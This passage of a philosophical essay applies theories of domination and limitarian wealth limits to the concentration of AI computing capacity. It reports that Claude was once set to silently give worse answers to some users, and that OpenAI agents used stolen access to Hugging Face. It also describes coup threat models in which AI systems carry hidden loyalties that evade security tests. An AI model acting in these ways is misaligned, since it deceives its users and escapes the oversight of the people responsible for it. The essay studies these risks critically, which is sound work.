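A holder of compute might harm nobody and still have too much power over others. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity. On this view, a slave whose kind master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could give one at any moment and the slave will act with that in mind. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) uses this definition to criticise advertising and social media companies, whose users can do little to hold them to account.

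The same argument applies to compute. Its premises are that nobody should be able to interfere in other people's lives at will and with impunity, and that whoever controls frontier computing capacity can do this or soon will be able to. The conclusion is that whoever holds this power should either lose it or face people who can check it.

Developers already interfere with their customers in small ways. Anthropic had a policy under which Claude could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. It reversed the policy after criticism, as Konwinski reports in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Pettit compares freedom to a row of open doors with no doorkeeper who could easily close, jam or conceal one. Anthropic's policy would have jammed a door in this sense, by making Claude less useful to these users without telling them.

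One reply is that customers can switch providers. If OpenAI closes an engineer's account, she can subscribe to Claude the same day, and OpenAI loses her subscription fee. Critics of Pettit such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer would also deny that a power takes away much freedom if its holder is very unlikely to use it.

This reply is stronger for some customers than for others. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, considers private power most dangerous to people's rights when four conditions hold at once: the service matters for economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can have them effectively reviewed. An ordinary subscriber can switch providers, but a security researcher who needs the cyber capabilities that OpenAI reserves for approved defenders is in a weaker position, since few other companies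 have anything comparable.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a much graver danger, that advanced AI could help one person or a small group seize power. In the past, people seizing power needed soldiers and officials to follow them, and enough refusals could defeat the attempt. Advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state or a general could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI project could build a secret loyalty to themselves into its systems, which might go undetected in security tests and emerge only after an army had started using them. Or a few insiders could keep for themselves systems that surpass human experts in strategy, weapons development and hacking. The last possibility depends most directly on compute, because whoever decides what runs on a developer's machines can divert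 capacity from paying customers to their own project.

The argument depends on AI systems being able to do the work of soldiers and officials reliably, and nobody has yet attempted such a coup. It therefore supports inexpensive precautions better than it supports expropriation. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar mostly propose such precautions: rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and access to the most capable systems for several independent parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one provider.

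Developers might answer that they exercise their power responsibly and are adding procedures to prove it. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) thinks this does not justify their having that power. Meta, for example, created an Oversight Board that works rather like a court and publishes reasoned opinions on the company's decisions about online speech. The board can make those decisions less arbitrary, but its existence does not justify Meta making them for so many people. However, Abiri defines power as legitimate when the people subject to it believe its holder exercises it rightfully. People can accept a ruler who dominates them, so widespread acceptance would not remove Pettit's objection.

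Governments can dominate people too, and they have police and armies to do it with. *AI-Enabled Coups* treats heads of state as possible plotters alongside company leaders. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise finds that people lose individual agency whether power is concentrated in companies or in states. Elections and courts restrain democratic governments, but Abiri warns that agencies weaken these restraints when they automate decisions without giving reasons or keeping records a judge can review. Elections also give foreigners no say, so if the US government took over OpenAI's computing capacity, a customer in Germany would still have no control over it.

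The domination argument therefore supports dividing control rather than moving it all to a new holder. It justifies removing owners' power to exclude users without review, and spreading the use of compute among several independent parties. Owners could keep the income. Transferring ownership would make sense only if owners kept using their title to escape every other check.

### Political equality and freedom of research

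Citizens can have grounds for complaint even when the holder of computing capacity answers to the courts. In a democracy they have an equal claim to influence the rules they live under, and some decisions by AI developers now work much like public rules. If OpenAI decides which hospitals and utilities count as trusted defenders, it determines who may use the best available tools against attackers. Citizens should therefore have a say in the criteria. Konwinski makes a similar point about Anthropic's withdrawn policy, objecting less to the decision than to the company's assumption that it was entitled to make it.

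Without limits, this argument would put most of the economy to a vote, because carmakers and supermarkets also make decisions that affect millions of people. Few would want a public ballot on each of those decisions. The argument is more plausible if it covers only decisions that distribute something people need and cannot easily get elsewhere. A legislature could then write the criteria for access to advanced cyber tools and leave OpenAI to apply them. The legislature would gain some control over who gets access, while OpenAI would keep its chips, its income and the daily running of the service.

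Researchers have a related claim, because the public needs someone other than the developers to check what frontier systems can do, and universities mostly lack the computing power to do it. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024 and that Epoch AI identified none from universities. In a survey of academic AI researchers that year, a typical respondent could use about four graphics processors at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Marciniak concludes that scientists may formally have full academic freedom and still be unable to investigate the systems that influence public policy.

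One can object that freedom of research protects scientists from interference but does not entitle them to expensive equipment. Nobody wrongs a physicist by failing to build her a particle accelerator, and academic researchers have done inventive work with small budgets. But when academics lack the computing capacity to test AI systems, the public has to rely on companies' own tests of products that millions of people use, and a missing accelerator has no such effect. Dependence on companies may also influence which questions researchers choose, and *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds evidence that this has already happened in work on AI safety.

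The claim is therefore to model access and enough compute to test and challenge what developers say. Universities could rent the machines, since the claim is to the use of computing capacity. Marciniak expressly rejects a general entitlement to unlimited resources, but it is unclear how much would be enough. The American government's pilot programme for sharing AI resources supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, but that figure does not show whether any of them could reproduce a frontier result.

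### Efficiency

Defenders of the present owners can argue that computing capacity should go to those who will produce the most with it. Large private companies can spread the cost of a model over many customers, and they invest their own money, which gives them a reason to build only what is worth building. If these premises hold, governments should not redistribute either the ownership of computing capacity or the income from it.

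Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions of dollars. A training cost of $3 billion would come to $300 per customer with ten million customers and $30 with a hundred million. *AI and the Economy* (2026) infers from such economies of scale that industries built on AI tend towards concentration. The effect is weaker for deployment, because capacity has to grow with the number of customers. Economies of scale are therefore a better reason for few companies to train frontier models than for few companies to own the machines that run them.

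They can also protect a company from competition, which would leave it free to raise prices. In the economic model of *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), the outcome depends on the ratio between how strongly a company's data improve its models and how quickly those data lose their value. Above a certain ratio, the leader's advantage reinforces itself and the industry moves towards monopoly, even if nobody breaks competition law. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts instead that many providers will sell AI at close to cost, much as electricity companies sell power.

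The two forecasts could each be right about a different part of the industry. Freely downloadable models and cheaper computation make it easier to compete with OpenAI, but according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) they do not end the dependence on advanced chips and very large clouds. Competition between models might then hold down prices for users while chip owners continue to do well. The 30 percent rise in chip rental prices in early 2026 is consistent with this, but a few months of prices are weak evidence of a lasting pattern.

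The premise that companies invest their own money is only partly true. Marciniak points out that public guarantees, pension funds, tax concessions and investments by regulated utilities can pass losses to households while the profits remain private. This is a good argument against the guarantees, but it does not show that a government would invest more wisely. Even *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a US-led public-private project, concedes that such a project would be more bureaucratic than the market.

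Efficiency is therefore mainly a reason to leave ownership as it is. If an owner held back capacity to keep prices high, efficiency would also be a reason to limit the owner's power to refuse customers, and perhaps to tax part of the income.

### Compute rents and access to scarce goods

The value of a claim to the chips' income depends on what the chips will earn. Economists call income that an owner receives because an asset is scarce "rent". *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy in which AI makes many products cheap while a good such as land remains in fixed supply. "Access" in this model means a person's share of the scarce good, not their ability to use a frontier AI system.

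A person's share, u, is a weighted average of her share of everyone's purchasing power and her share in the ownership of the land:

u = (1 − δ) × b/Z + δ × ε

Here b is the money she has left after paying for AI products, before any income from land, and Z is the total of this money across all people. ε is the fraction of the land she owns. δ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly people prefer land to other spending. If she owns a fraction κ of all compute, b includes κ × R, where R is the total rent that compute earns. With Z unchanged, moving from no compute to all of it raises her share of the land by:

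(1 − δ) × R / Z

If R falls to zero, owning compute no longer affects access. Song compares two cases as AI becomes more productive.

| Role of compute | Rent at the start | Rent at the end | Effect of ownership on access at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input among several | 64.28 | 0.00000378 | About 0 |
| Hard limit on output | 445.50 | 606.53 | 0.3033 |

When compute is one input among several, its owners receive a constant 35 percent of spending on AI products. Demand for these products is fixed, so spending on them falls as they get cheaper, and so does the rent paid to compute owners. The chips no longer earn much, even though their stock is still fixed.

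When compute puts a hard limit on output, users want more than the machines can deliver and bid up the price, so the rent persists even if every other cost disappears. The published result is consistent with a δ of one half and a Z of about 1,000, since 0.5 × 606.53 / 1,000 is 0.3033. With that result, someone who owned a tenth of all compute would own a share of the land about three percentage points larger than that of an otherwise identical person who owned no compute.

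The shortage of 2026 looks more like the second case. It may not last, because high rents encourage companies to build more data centres, which Song acknowledges the model leaves out. The figures come from a simulation with invented inputs, so they cannot show the size of the effect in a real economy. Song also used generative AI extensively for the derivations, and according to the paper, its human authors have not yet completed a final check of the proofs, though the ownership formula is short enough to verify by hand.

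Spreading ownership more equally would not always make access more equal. In a simulation of 200 people, equalizing land ownership reduced inequality when the people with the most land also had the most purchasing power, but increased it when people with more land had less purchasing power. A government distributing shares in compute would therefore need to know what else the recipients owned.

Falling rents would weaken the case for taking income from chip owners, but they would weaken the domination argument much less, because even a cheap data centre could be used in a coup. Song notes that ownership can bring political influence and the power to exclude others even when the rent is zero.

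### Few holders or many

The risk of accidents is a reason to limit how many organizations hold frontier computing capacity. Suppose each company with dangerous computing capacity has a 2 percent chance of causing a serious accident each year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one accident in a year is then about 10 percent with five companies and 64 percent with fifty. Competition may also make each company less careful. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes developers who want to slow down, or claim to, but expect others to overtake them if they do. A single project could set its own pace. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* accepts that its plan might reduce the number of leading projects from about four to one, but adds that rising costs are concentrating power anyway.

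Fear that one party will dominate is a reason to divide control of frontier AI computing capacity among many. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), by a researcher who works on AI safety, argues that no government, company or AI system should have a monopoly on intelligence. It cites the McCarthy era, when Soviet spies were a real threat but Americans later decided that they had given up too much freedom to fight them. The essay also expresses doubt that a society can centralise control for safety and disperse it again afterwards.

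Konwinski thinks dispersal would itself make AI safer, because more researchers would find more mistakes. The Hugging Face incident only partly supports this. Outsiders might have caught what OpenAI's staff overlooked, but they would have needed access to OpenAI's records, not fifty laboratories of their own running equally dangerous tests.

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) combines the two approaches by letting public, private and open-source developers compete under central limits on catastrophic risks. This is possible because one public body could hold the power to stop a computation while many parties decided what to run and whom to serve. But officials who can stop any computation can stop a critic's or a rival's, so they would dominate developers unless the law let them act only against listed dangers and gave developers a quick appeal to a court. A world authority would need even stronger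 limits, since nobody could move out of its reach.

The power to stop a dangerous use of computing also depends on someone noticing the danger in time. OpenAI's agents were using stolen access to Hugging Face by 11 July, but OpenAI did not begin shutting down the tests until 19 July, even though it owned the experiment and had security staff. An outside body watching fifty developers would probably have been slower. Until such a body can detect an attack within hours, spreading the most dangerous capabilities among many holders will increase the risk of accidents, even if it protects people against domination.

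## The presumption against very large holdings

Judging whether a person is entitled to a fortune usually takes information that nobody has. Judging by how she acquired it requires the history of every earlier transfer, and judging by merit requires a measure of what she contributed. Governments still have to either tax fortunes or leave them alone. Some philosophers therefore propose presuming that very large fortunes are unjust unless there is good reason to think otherwise. Unlike Nozick's rule of thumb for unknown histories, this presumption sets an upper limit. It comes from limitarianism, a broader view about personal wealth.

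### Robeyns's upper limit

The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns coined the term "limitarianism" in 2017. In *Why Limitarianism?* (2023), she restates the thesis that, in the world as it is, nobody should have more than a certain amount of valuable goods, in particular income and wealth. She first set the limit at the amount a person needs to flourish fully. By flourishing she means the material side of a good life, which a political community would measure with a public list of goods such as housing, health care and transport. For example, someone in Europe today needs to be able to travel a few hundred miles by car or public transport, but does not need a private jet. Robeyns calls wealth above this limit surplus wealth because it adds nothing to flourishing as the community defines it, even if the owner enjoys it.

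Robeyns does not think wealth is bad in itself. If everybody flourished and money could not buy political influence, she would redistribute nothing. She would also see no injustice in a billionaire's fortune if he were the only survivor of a nuclear war. Her thesis covers only wealth people keep for themselves, and she has yet to work out how to separate this from wealth someone has as part of a company.

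Robeyns's democratic argument starts from the premise that citizens should not have more political influence because they are richer. Rich people can finance candidates, buy media companies, hire lobbyists and pay for research that suits them. Laws stop only some of this, so she concludes that a democracy has to limit the fortunes themselves. Surplus wealth especially worries her because its owners, unlike a teacher who donates a month's salary, can spend it on politics without giving up anything they need.

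Robeyns argues from unmet needs that surplus wealth should pay for urgent things that people lack, from food and housing to protection against climate change. She imagines a society whose lower class has 10 units of wealth, middle class 30 and upper class 60. The poverty line is 20, and 50 is enough to flourish fully. Lifting the lower class out of poverty costs 10 units. If the other two classes pay 5 each, the result is 20, 25 and 55, and the middle class has given up wealth it needed while the upper class still has a surplus. If the upper class pays all 10, the result is 20, 30 and 50. Someone who only wants everyone to escape poverty can accept either outcome, but Robeyns would make the upper class pay.

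Huseby (2023), in *The Limits of Limitarianism*, objects that neither argument needs an upper limit. If everyone were equally super-rich, nobody would have more political influence than anyone else, so the problem must be inequality, not surplus wealth. Suppose A has 5, B has 15 and the limit is 10. A limitarian can stop after taking 5 from B, although B still has twice as much as A. An egalitarian would give each 10. The argument from unmet needs does not support a permanent limit either, because once society has met all urgent needs, the rich may keep any remaining surplus. *The Expressive Injustice of Being Rich* (2024) calls this the redundancy objection.

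Robeyns replies that poor people would mostly spend extra income on their own living standards, so giving them more does less for political equality than reducing what the richest have. She also rejects strict equality of outcomes, because people who work longer or do more dangerous jobs may justifiably earn more. Huseby is right that the limit is only a means to other ends. That doesn't make it redundant, any more than it makes a speed limit redundant, but its defenders have to show that it works.

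### Pattern, principle or presumption

Dick Timmer, in *Limitarianism* (2021), considers whether an upper limit on wealth could be an ideal pattern, which describes how a perfectly just society would distribute wealth. He rejects this reading because a large fortune would do no harm in a society without poverty or unfair political influence.

The presumption could also be a mid-level principle, which links general theories of justice to particular policies. People can accept such a principle without agreeing on a theory. Sufficientarians, who want everyone to have enough, and prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, could both vote for a wealth limit that helps to end poverty. They would still have to weigh the limit against other considerations, such as its effect on the economy and whether the state could enforce it.

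Or the limit could be a presumption, a rule for deciding without enough knowledge. Courts treat a defendant as innocent until the prosecution proves guilt, and they can declare a missing person dead without conclusive proof. Decisive evidence overturns either presumption. Timmer defends the limit as both a mid-level principle and a presumption.

Timmer's 2021 definition of presumptive limitarianism is a rule for judging distributions. If some people's wealth is above the limit, we have reasons to regard the distribution as unjust, unless there are "substantive reasons to the contrary". *Presumptive Limitarianism* (Timmer 2023) turns this into a rule for action. Unless decision-makers have substantive reasons to think otherwise, they "must act as if there is an upper limit" to the wealth a person may have. Substantive reasons draw on knowledge of the correct principle of distribution and of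 the relevant facts about people, such as how hard they worked.

Timmer endorses both definitions, but the one that uses "must" is stronger. It leaves an official less room than a reason to regard something as unjust, which other considerations can outweigh. He has also extended the presumption to more cases. In 2021 he applied it where decision-makers did not know the relevant facts about people. Since 2023 he has also applied it where they do not know, or cannot agree on, the right principle. People have always disagreed about distributive justice, so the newer presumption would apply almost everywhere.

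Timmer took the idea from a presumption of equality that Juha Räikkä defends. In *On the presumption of equality*, Räikkä (2019) argues that someone who distributes goods should give equal shares when she does not know the right criterion or the relevant facts about people and cannot postpone the decision. Timmer quotes a fuller wording, which also requires that the information not be easily available and that her ignorance not be her own fault. Räikkä warns against confusing this presumption with the claim that people are alike in the relevant respects. The distributor may suspect that they differ and still have to treat them equally, because she does not know how they differ.

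Räikkä's conditions about delay, availability and fault keep people from using ignorance as an excuse. A tax office, for example, should not be able to plead ignorance if it could settle the question by opening a file, or if it shredded the file. Timmer's own definitions leave these conditions out, so an official who followed the definitions strictly could impose a limit even where a few months of investigation would have shown who was entitled to what.

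Officials usually know something about the case before them, so Timmer gives the presumption less weight as their knowledge and agreement grow. He writes that presumptions apply until someone presents decisive evidence or arguments against them, but he does not specify what would be decisive. The standard matters because most billionaires could probably produce reasonable indications of entitlement, but hardly any could prove it beyond reasonable doubt.

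### Four goods for Adam and Eve

Timmer illustrates the reasoning with an example in which Jesse wants to reward whichever of Adam and Eve wrote the longer poem, but the poems get lost before he can read them. He splits the reward evenly, although he may well believe that one of them earned more. Timmer then supposes that Jesse has four goods to distribute according to some principle, such as desert, and does not know how well Adam and Eve meet it. For all Jesse knows, either might deserve all four.

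If Jesse gives them two each, the worst possibility is that one of them deserved everything and is two short. If he gives Adam three and Eve one, Eve may have deserved all four and be three short. If he gives Adam everything, Eve may be four short. In each case, the other person's excess equals the shortfall.

| Division | Largest possible misallocation | Average misallocation | Allowed under a limit of three? |
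|---|---|---|---|
| 2–2 | 2 | 1.2 | Yes |
| 3–1 or 1–3 | 3 | 1.4 | Yes |
| 4–0 or 0–4 | 4 | 2.0 | No |

Timmer considers only the worst case. The averages also favour the equal split, if each of the five possible divisions is equally likely to be right. This fits the argument in *Presumption of Equality as a Requirement of Fairness* (2011) that equal treatment minimises expected unfairness when there is no information to tell people apart. If Jesse knew that Adam usually writes longer poems, the averages would shift towards giving Adam more, but the worst cases would stay the same.

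Under a limit of three, Jesse cannot give everything to one person. He can still choose 2–2, 3–1 or 1–3, and the limit gives him no reason to prefer one over another, even though an unequal split risks a larger mistake. The limit reduces the largest possible misallocation from four to three, while an equal split would reduce it to two.

In the example, Jesse hands out goods that nobody owns yet, but a government that limits wealth takes it from people who already hold it. Taking something from its rightful owner may be worse than letting someone keep a windfall he did not deserve. A billionaire could even cite the presumption of innocence and ask the state to leave his fortune alone until somebody proves it unjust. Timmer therefore needs a reason to put the burden of proof on the rich. He offers three arguments, and Huseby attacks each one.

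### The argument from equality

In 2021 Timmer argued that anyone who accepts the presumption of equality should also accept a limit on wealth, which the presumption supports "by implication". If people should have equal wealth unless there are reasons against it, he reasoned, then very large shares are especially suspect, and a limit at least keeps inequality within bounds.

Huseby shows that it does not. A limit of 3 permits a 3–1 split, which the presumption of equality forbids. When people start with different amounts, the presumption of equality can also require a split that the limit forbids. Suppose the limit is 10, one worker has 6, another has 10, and their employer has 4 units to pay out without knowing who did more of the work. Under the presumption of equality, each worker gets 2, so they end up with 8 and 12, and the richer worker is over the limit. Under the limit, the poorer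 worker gets all 4 and both end up with 10.

Timmer disputes part of the second example. Egalitarians often support progressive taxes, which take more from people who already have a lot, so he thinks a presumption of equality should also consider what people start with. But he concedes the main point, that a commitment to equality does not logically imply a wealth limit. He now argues that egalitarians should support the limit as a mid-level principle, because it would probably reduce inequality they object to.

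After this concession, the argument depends on facts about politics and economics. An egalitarian has good reason to vote for a limit if strict equality is unachievable and the limit would narrow the gap, which seems likely in a country with many billionaires. She would have less reason to vote for it if she could get a generous minimum income instead, and the presumption of equality gives her no reason to prefer the limit.

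### The argument from surplus wealth

Timmer next argues that wealth above some level has no moral value for its holder, or too little to justify keeping it when others could use it. If everything above three goods is surplus, it is better for Jesse to divide four goods 1–3 than 4–0, because then nobody has a surplus. Timmer doubts that Adam could deserve a fourth good in that case, however hard he had worked.

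Huseby thinks this is really a sufficientarian argument, since it assumes that wealth below the line is worth more than wealth above it. He also finds it hard to see what the line refers to if limitarianism is not a theory of what people should have. Timmer replies that he needs only the weaker assumption that some improvements below the line, such as meeting urgent needs, are worth more than what the rich would lose. His view is about where the money can come from without doing serious harm, and it leaves open how to rank everything else.

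Timmer finds a more serious problem in Huseby's discussion. A presumption is for people who lack knowledge. In November 2021 Elon Musk became the first person worth more than $300 billion, according to Forbes, while hundreds of millions of people lived in extreme poverty. An official who knows this, and knows that ending poverty matters more than adding to such a fortune, does not need a presumption. Timmer answers that the exact level at which wealth becomes surplus is still uncertain, but officials can judge that a fortune of that size is very unlikely to benefit its holder enough to justify leaving it with him.

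This argument is convincing for the largest fortunes, but officials most need a rule for fortunes near the line. The argument is weak there because officials cannot tell whether the wealth is surplus.

### The argument from lack of knowledge

Many theories of justice would distribute wealth according to effort, talent or contribution. Nobody can measure these for every taxpayer, and a government that tried would have to intrude on people's privacy. Wages do not measure them either. Timmer cites the philosopher Joseph Heath, who argues that markets direct labour to its best use and do not pay people what they deserve. Officials may still know that political equality and urgent needs matter. Timmer thinks they also know, without investigating individual taxpayers, that a distribution without very large fortunes is more likely to be compatible with both.

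Even if officials always know something about individuals, this partial knowledge leaves some room for the presumption. Officials may know, for example, that Adam works twice as many hours as Eve. Timmer points out that even if hours are what counts, it does not follow that Adam should have twice as much wealth, since the two may have started with different amounts.

Huseby objects that the argument favours a limit no more than it favours the alternatives. Officials who care about political equality could presume that people should have equal shares, and those who care about urgent needs could presume that everyone should have enough. Timmer accepts that a perfectly equal society would protect political equality better than one with only a wealth limit. His case for the limit is mainly practical. A society could probably achieve it more easily, it concerns only the richest people, and it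 helps to settle who should pay for fighting poverty. An extra dollar also matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so Timmer expects that focusing on the richest would avoid more of the harm from misallocated wealth.

That last point is also the best answer to a billionaire who cites the presumption of innocence. An innocent person who is imprisoned loses years of her life, whereas someone with $300 billion who wrongly loses a third of it can live much as before. This answer is less convincing to people who think it is wrong to take what belongs to someone, however little she misses it.

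### When a limit shrinks the total

In the table, Jesse always has four goods to distribute, but in practice a limit on wealth may also affect the total. Timmer compares a 1–3 division between Adam and Eve with a 2–4 division, which gives both of them more. Eve exceeds the limit of three under 2–4, so a limitarian seems to have to choose 1–3 and leave Adam, the poorer of the two, with one good instead of two.

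Timmer replies that an official who knows all this no longer needs the presumption. If Eve's extra wealth makes Adam better off, that is a substantive reason to allow it. He adds that Adam might still be worse off under 2–4 in a way the numbers do not measure, such as by losing social standing or political influence. *Limitarianism, Institutionalism, and Justice* (Berkey 2022) makes a related point about limitarianism in general. Once a distribution satisfies the demands behind the limit, such as meeting urgent needs, a change that benefits some people and harms nobody does not violate it. Another article called *The Limits of Limitarianism*, by Caranti and Alì, notes that Robeyns can avoid the objection because she does not regard having too much as bad in itself.

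Officials rarely know whether they face a choice of this kind. An investor will claim that his fortune makes everyone better off, and his critics will claim that it comes at other people's expense. Much of the practical effect of presumptive limitarianism is that the investor has to supply the evidence, when otherwise his critics would have to.

### Incentives, influence and the defence of billionaires

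In a critique of Robeyns's democratic argument, Alexandru Volacu and Adelin Costin Dumitru made some points the investor could use. They took her to advocate a 100 percent tax on all income above the limit. They argued that such a tax would discourage rich people from producing more, and the state would collect less money for urgent needs. It would also take money that generous rich people might have given to good causes, such as the fight against climate change.

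Robeyns accepts that the actual tax rate may have to be lower to preserve incentives. Timmer (2018), in *Defending the Democratic Argument for Limitarianism*, replies that limitarians have other policies available. One is the Rignano scheme, an inheritance tax that takes a larger share of the wealth a person inherited than of the wealth she made. Suppose a woman inherits $10 million and leaves $15 million. The tax might take a fifth of the $5 million she added and four-fifths of the $10 million she inherited, so her children would receive $6 million. They would receive only $2 million if she had added nothing, so she has a reason to keep working. Timmer also doubts that rich donors distribute money fairly, and points out that people who are well off but not rich can pool their donations.

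The Rignano scheme would slow the growth of family fortunes over generations. But a founder who made $100 billion could keep it for life and use it to influence politics for decades. Timmer thus answers the objection about incentives partly by giving up the limit on new fortunes, which threaten political equality as much as old ones do.

Volacu and Dumitru also doubt that a limit would secure political equality. In their example, everyone has €100,000. One person spends it on a holiday and another on politics, and the second will have far more influence if they join forces with like-minded people. Timmer accepts that a limit is only a partial remedy and that a democracy needs other measures, but replies that under a limit, everyone who spends money on politics has to give up something comparable. This is a fair answer, because the unequal influence in the example comes from people's choices,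 whereas in a society with billionaires much of it comes from their wealth. Abumere (2024), in *The distributive justice doctrine of limitarianism*, agrees that the doctrine can deal with both objections and wants to extend it to countries that are not democracies.

Jessica Flanigan and Christopher Freiman reject wealth limits altogether in *Wealth Without Limits* (2022), a defence of billionaires. They and other critics doubt that a limit would do much to advance political equality or meet urgent needs. Timmer, by contrast, thinks it quite unlikely that any common principle of justice could justify a fortune like Musk's.

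A sound defence of billionaires would give officials a substantive reason to set the presumption aside. Nozick's theory, if correct, would give them such a reason for a founder whose customers all paid her freely. But officials may find the theory plausible without knowing that it is correct, and under Timmer's 2023 definition their disagreement about it is a reason to apply the limit. Defenders of billionaires could fairly complain that this treats their view as part of the uncertainty and then decides against them. Timmer could answer that a default of no limit would decide against everyone else. Since neither default is neutral, the choice has to depend on which default's mistakes would do more harm.

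### Fixed and relative limits

How much harm a limit prevents depends on where it is set. Robeyns originally proposed an absolute threshold, an amount that is the same for everyone in a society regardless of what others have. Harel Ben Shahar, in *Limitarianism and Relative Thresholds* (2025), argues for a relative threshold, which depends on how much other people have.

Suppose 100 units are enough to flourish fully, and political equality is lost once the rich have 25 times as much as the poor. In one society the poor have 5 units and the rich have 125, while in another the poor have 3 and the rich have 75. The rich dominate politics equally in both, but a limit of 100 affects only the first. A relative limit, set slightly below 25 times what the poor have, would affect both. Robeyns now accepts that her democratic argument may require a relative limit. *A Neo-Republican Argument for Limitarianism*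 likewise sets the limit at the point where wealthy people begin to dominate public decisions, whether or not they need the money to flourish.

Harel Ben Shahar thinks a relative limit also suits the argument from unmet needs, because what counts as an urgent need depends partly on what others have. Going without vaccinations wronged nobody before vaccines existed, but someone who lacks them today, when they are cheap and common, can reasonably complain. She admits that a relative limit does not follow from this, and that it would rarely raise exactly the sum needed to meet urgent needs.

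Harel Ben Shahar also expects a relative limit to preserve incentives, since the rich may become richer as long as the poor keep up. In 2016 Israel barred senior managers in financial companies from earning more than 35 times their company's lowest salary. She says the most notable result was that contract workers' wages rose, which allowed the managers' pay to stay high. This example only partly supports her, because a company can raise the lowest salary it pays, but hardly any individual can raise the income of the poorest people in a whole country. Someone who has reached a national limit would therefore have little reason to earn more unless the government or many other rich people also helped to raise that income.

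A relative limit could also apply to people who are not rich by ordinary standards. If the worst off in a society live on five cents a day, someone with more than five dollars a day would exceed a limit of 100 to 1. Harel Ben Shahar accepts this result unless everyone is starving, because a person so much better off than her neighbours almost always has secure access to necessities. This person would not exceed Robeyns's original limit, and many people will think that is the better result.

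The limit could be a maximum gap in money, a maximum share of a society's wealth, or a maximum ratio between the rich and others. Harel Ben Shahar considers the gap the least useful, since people tend to judge whether a gap of $2 million is too large by looking at what others earn. A maximum share might miss a very rich person in a country with a large and prosperous middle class. A ratio would cover that person if the poor were badly off. Harel Ben Shahar cites an estimate by Ali and Caranti that political equality in the United States requires an income ratio of no more than 29 to 1. Ratios are harder to use for wealth, because many people own nothing or are in debt, and no multiple of their wealth would give a usable limit. Comparing the rich with the average would avoid this problem.

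Harel Ben Shahar leaves the exact wealth limit to economists and other social scientists, who would have to model the effects of different limits in each society. If several limits would work, she recommends a high one that affects only the most extreme wealth. Timmer is confident that officials who cannot determine the limit can still be sure that billionaires are above it.

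## Whether the presumption can be applied to computing capacity

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and nobody has established whether it is entitled to all the power this gives it. Timmer wrote about personal wealth, but his presumption seems to fit such cases too. No published work appears to apply limitarianism to computing capacity, so the argument below is a new extension of his view, and neither he nor Robeyns has endorsed it.

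The nearest published attempt is *Corporate Limitarianism*, a student-journal article that extends Robeyns's limit on wealth to very large corporations. American courts have given corporations many of the rights people have, including free speech, so the article considers whether they should also face a limit on wealth. The analogy is weak because a company cannot flourish as a person can, so there is no amount above which its wealth becomes surplus in Robeyns's sense. Her democratic argument applies more easily, since a company can pay for lobbyists just as a rich person can.

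### From personal wealth to company chips

Limitarianism can apply to resources other than money. *Introducing the Philosophy of Limitarianism* describes the view as an upper limit on goods or resources that are scarce and valuable, and AI chips are both. But the chips are usually held by a company, and a limit on its shareholders' personal wealth would do little to restrict how many it holds.

Claassen and Robeyns (2024), in *Can businesses flourish in a world with a cap on personal wealth?*, use a limit of 10 million pounds, euros or dollars for the sake of discussion. If a million people each owned $1 million worth of shares in the same company, none of them would exceed this limit, but the company would be worth $1 trillion and could own a large part of the world's compute.

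A founder who exceeded the wealth limit could comply and still run the company. Claassen and Robeyns propose separating the right to a share of the profits from the right to vote, so that founders would give up only profit rights. In 2024, Mark Zuckerberg's shares carried 61 percent of the votes at Meta but only 13 percent of the profit rights. Under this proposal, he could give away nearly all of the 13 percent and still decide what happens to about a tenth of the world's AI compute. A reader, Mike Huben, objected in the comments that whoever controls the corporation would then control the harmful effects of concentrated wealth. Robeyns replied that the article dealt only with whether private companies are compatible with a wealth limit. This is a fair reply, but anyone worried about compute would then have to limit the company's holding directly.

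A direct limit would also affect people who are not rich enough to ignore the loss. If a government took a third of Google's chips, pension funds, small investors and Google's customers would bear part of the loss.

Chips also differ from money, which matters less to people the more of it they have. An extra chip in a large data centre may be as useful as the first, or more useful, because a frontier training run needs many thousands of chips working together. If ten companies each had a tenth of the necessary chips, perhaps none could train a frontier model. The argument from surplus wealth therefore applies to compute only when chips are idle, and the objection that a limit may shrink the total becomes more serious.

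The argument about power holds up better because it does not depend on how whoever has the power behaves. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) objects to the unequal relationship itself, even when people use AI for good ends.

Size is only a rough guide to such power. In *The Corporate Power Trilemma*, Bennett and Claassen (2022) note that every firm has economic power, since it decides what to produce and whom to hire. In their terms, a firm has market power only when weak competition gives it discretion over how to use that economic power. A company that had to rent out a million chips to anyone who paid the going price would have little discretion. OpenAI owns hardly any chips but has considerable discretion, because it chooses which security researchers get its best cyber tools.

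The presumption would therefore have to cover control. A regulator must act as if there is an upper limit to the frontier computing capacity one organisation may control, unless the regulator has substantive reasons to think otherwise. Rented capacity would count toward that limit if the tenant decides what runs on it and who may use the results.

*A Neo-Republican Argument for Limitarianism* suggests setting the limit at the point where a holding brings disproportionate opportunities for political influence. People will disagree about where that point is, and Timmer suggests that they could vote on the level or consult experts. A limit set as a fixed number of chips would soon be out of date. If the world's stock tripled in a year and Google bought nothing, its 5 million H100-equivalents would fall from about 25 percent of that stock to about 8 percent.

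### Räikkä's conditions

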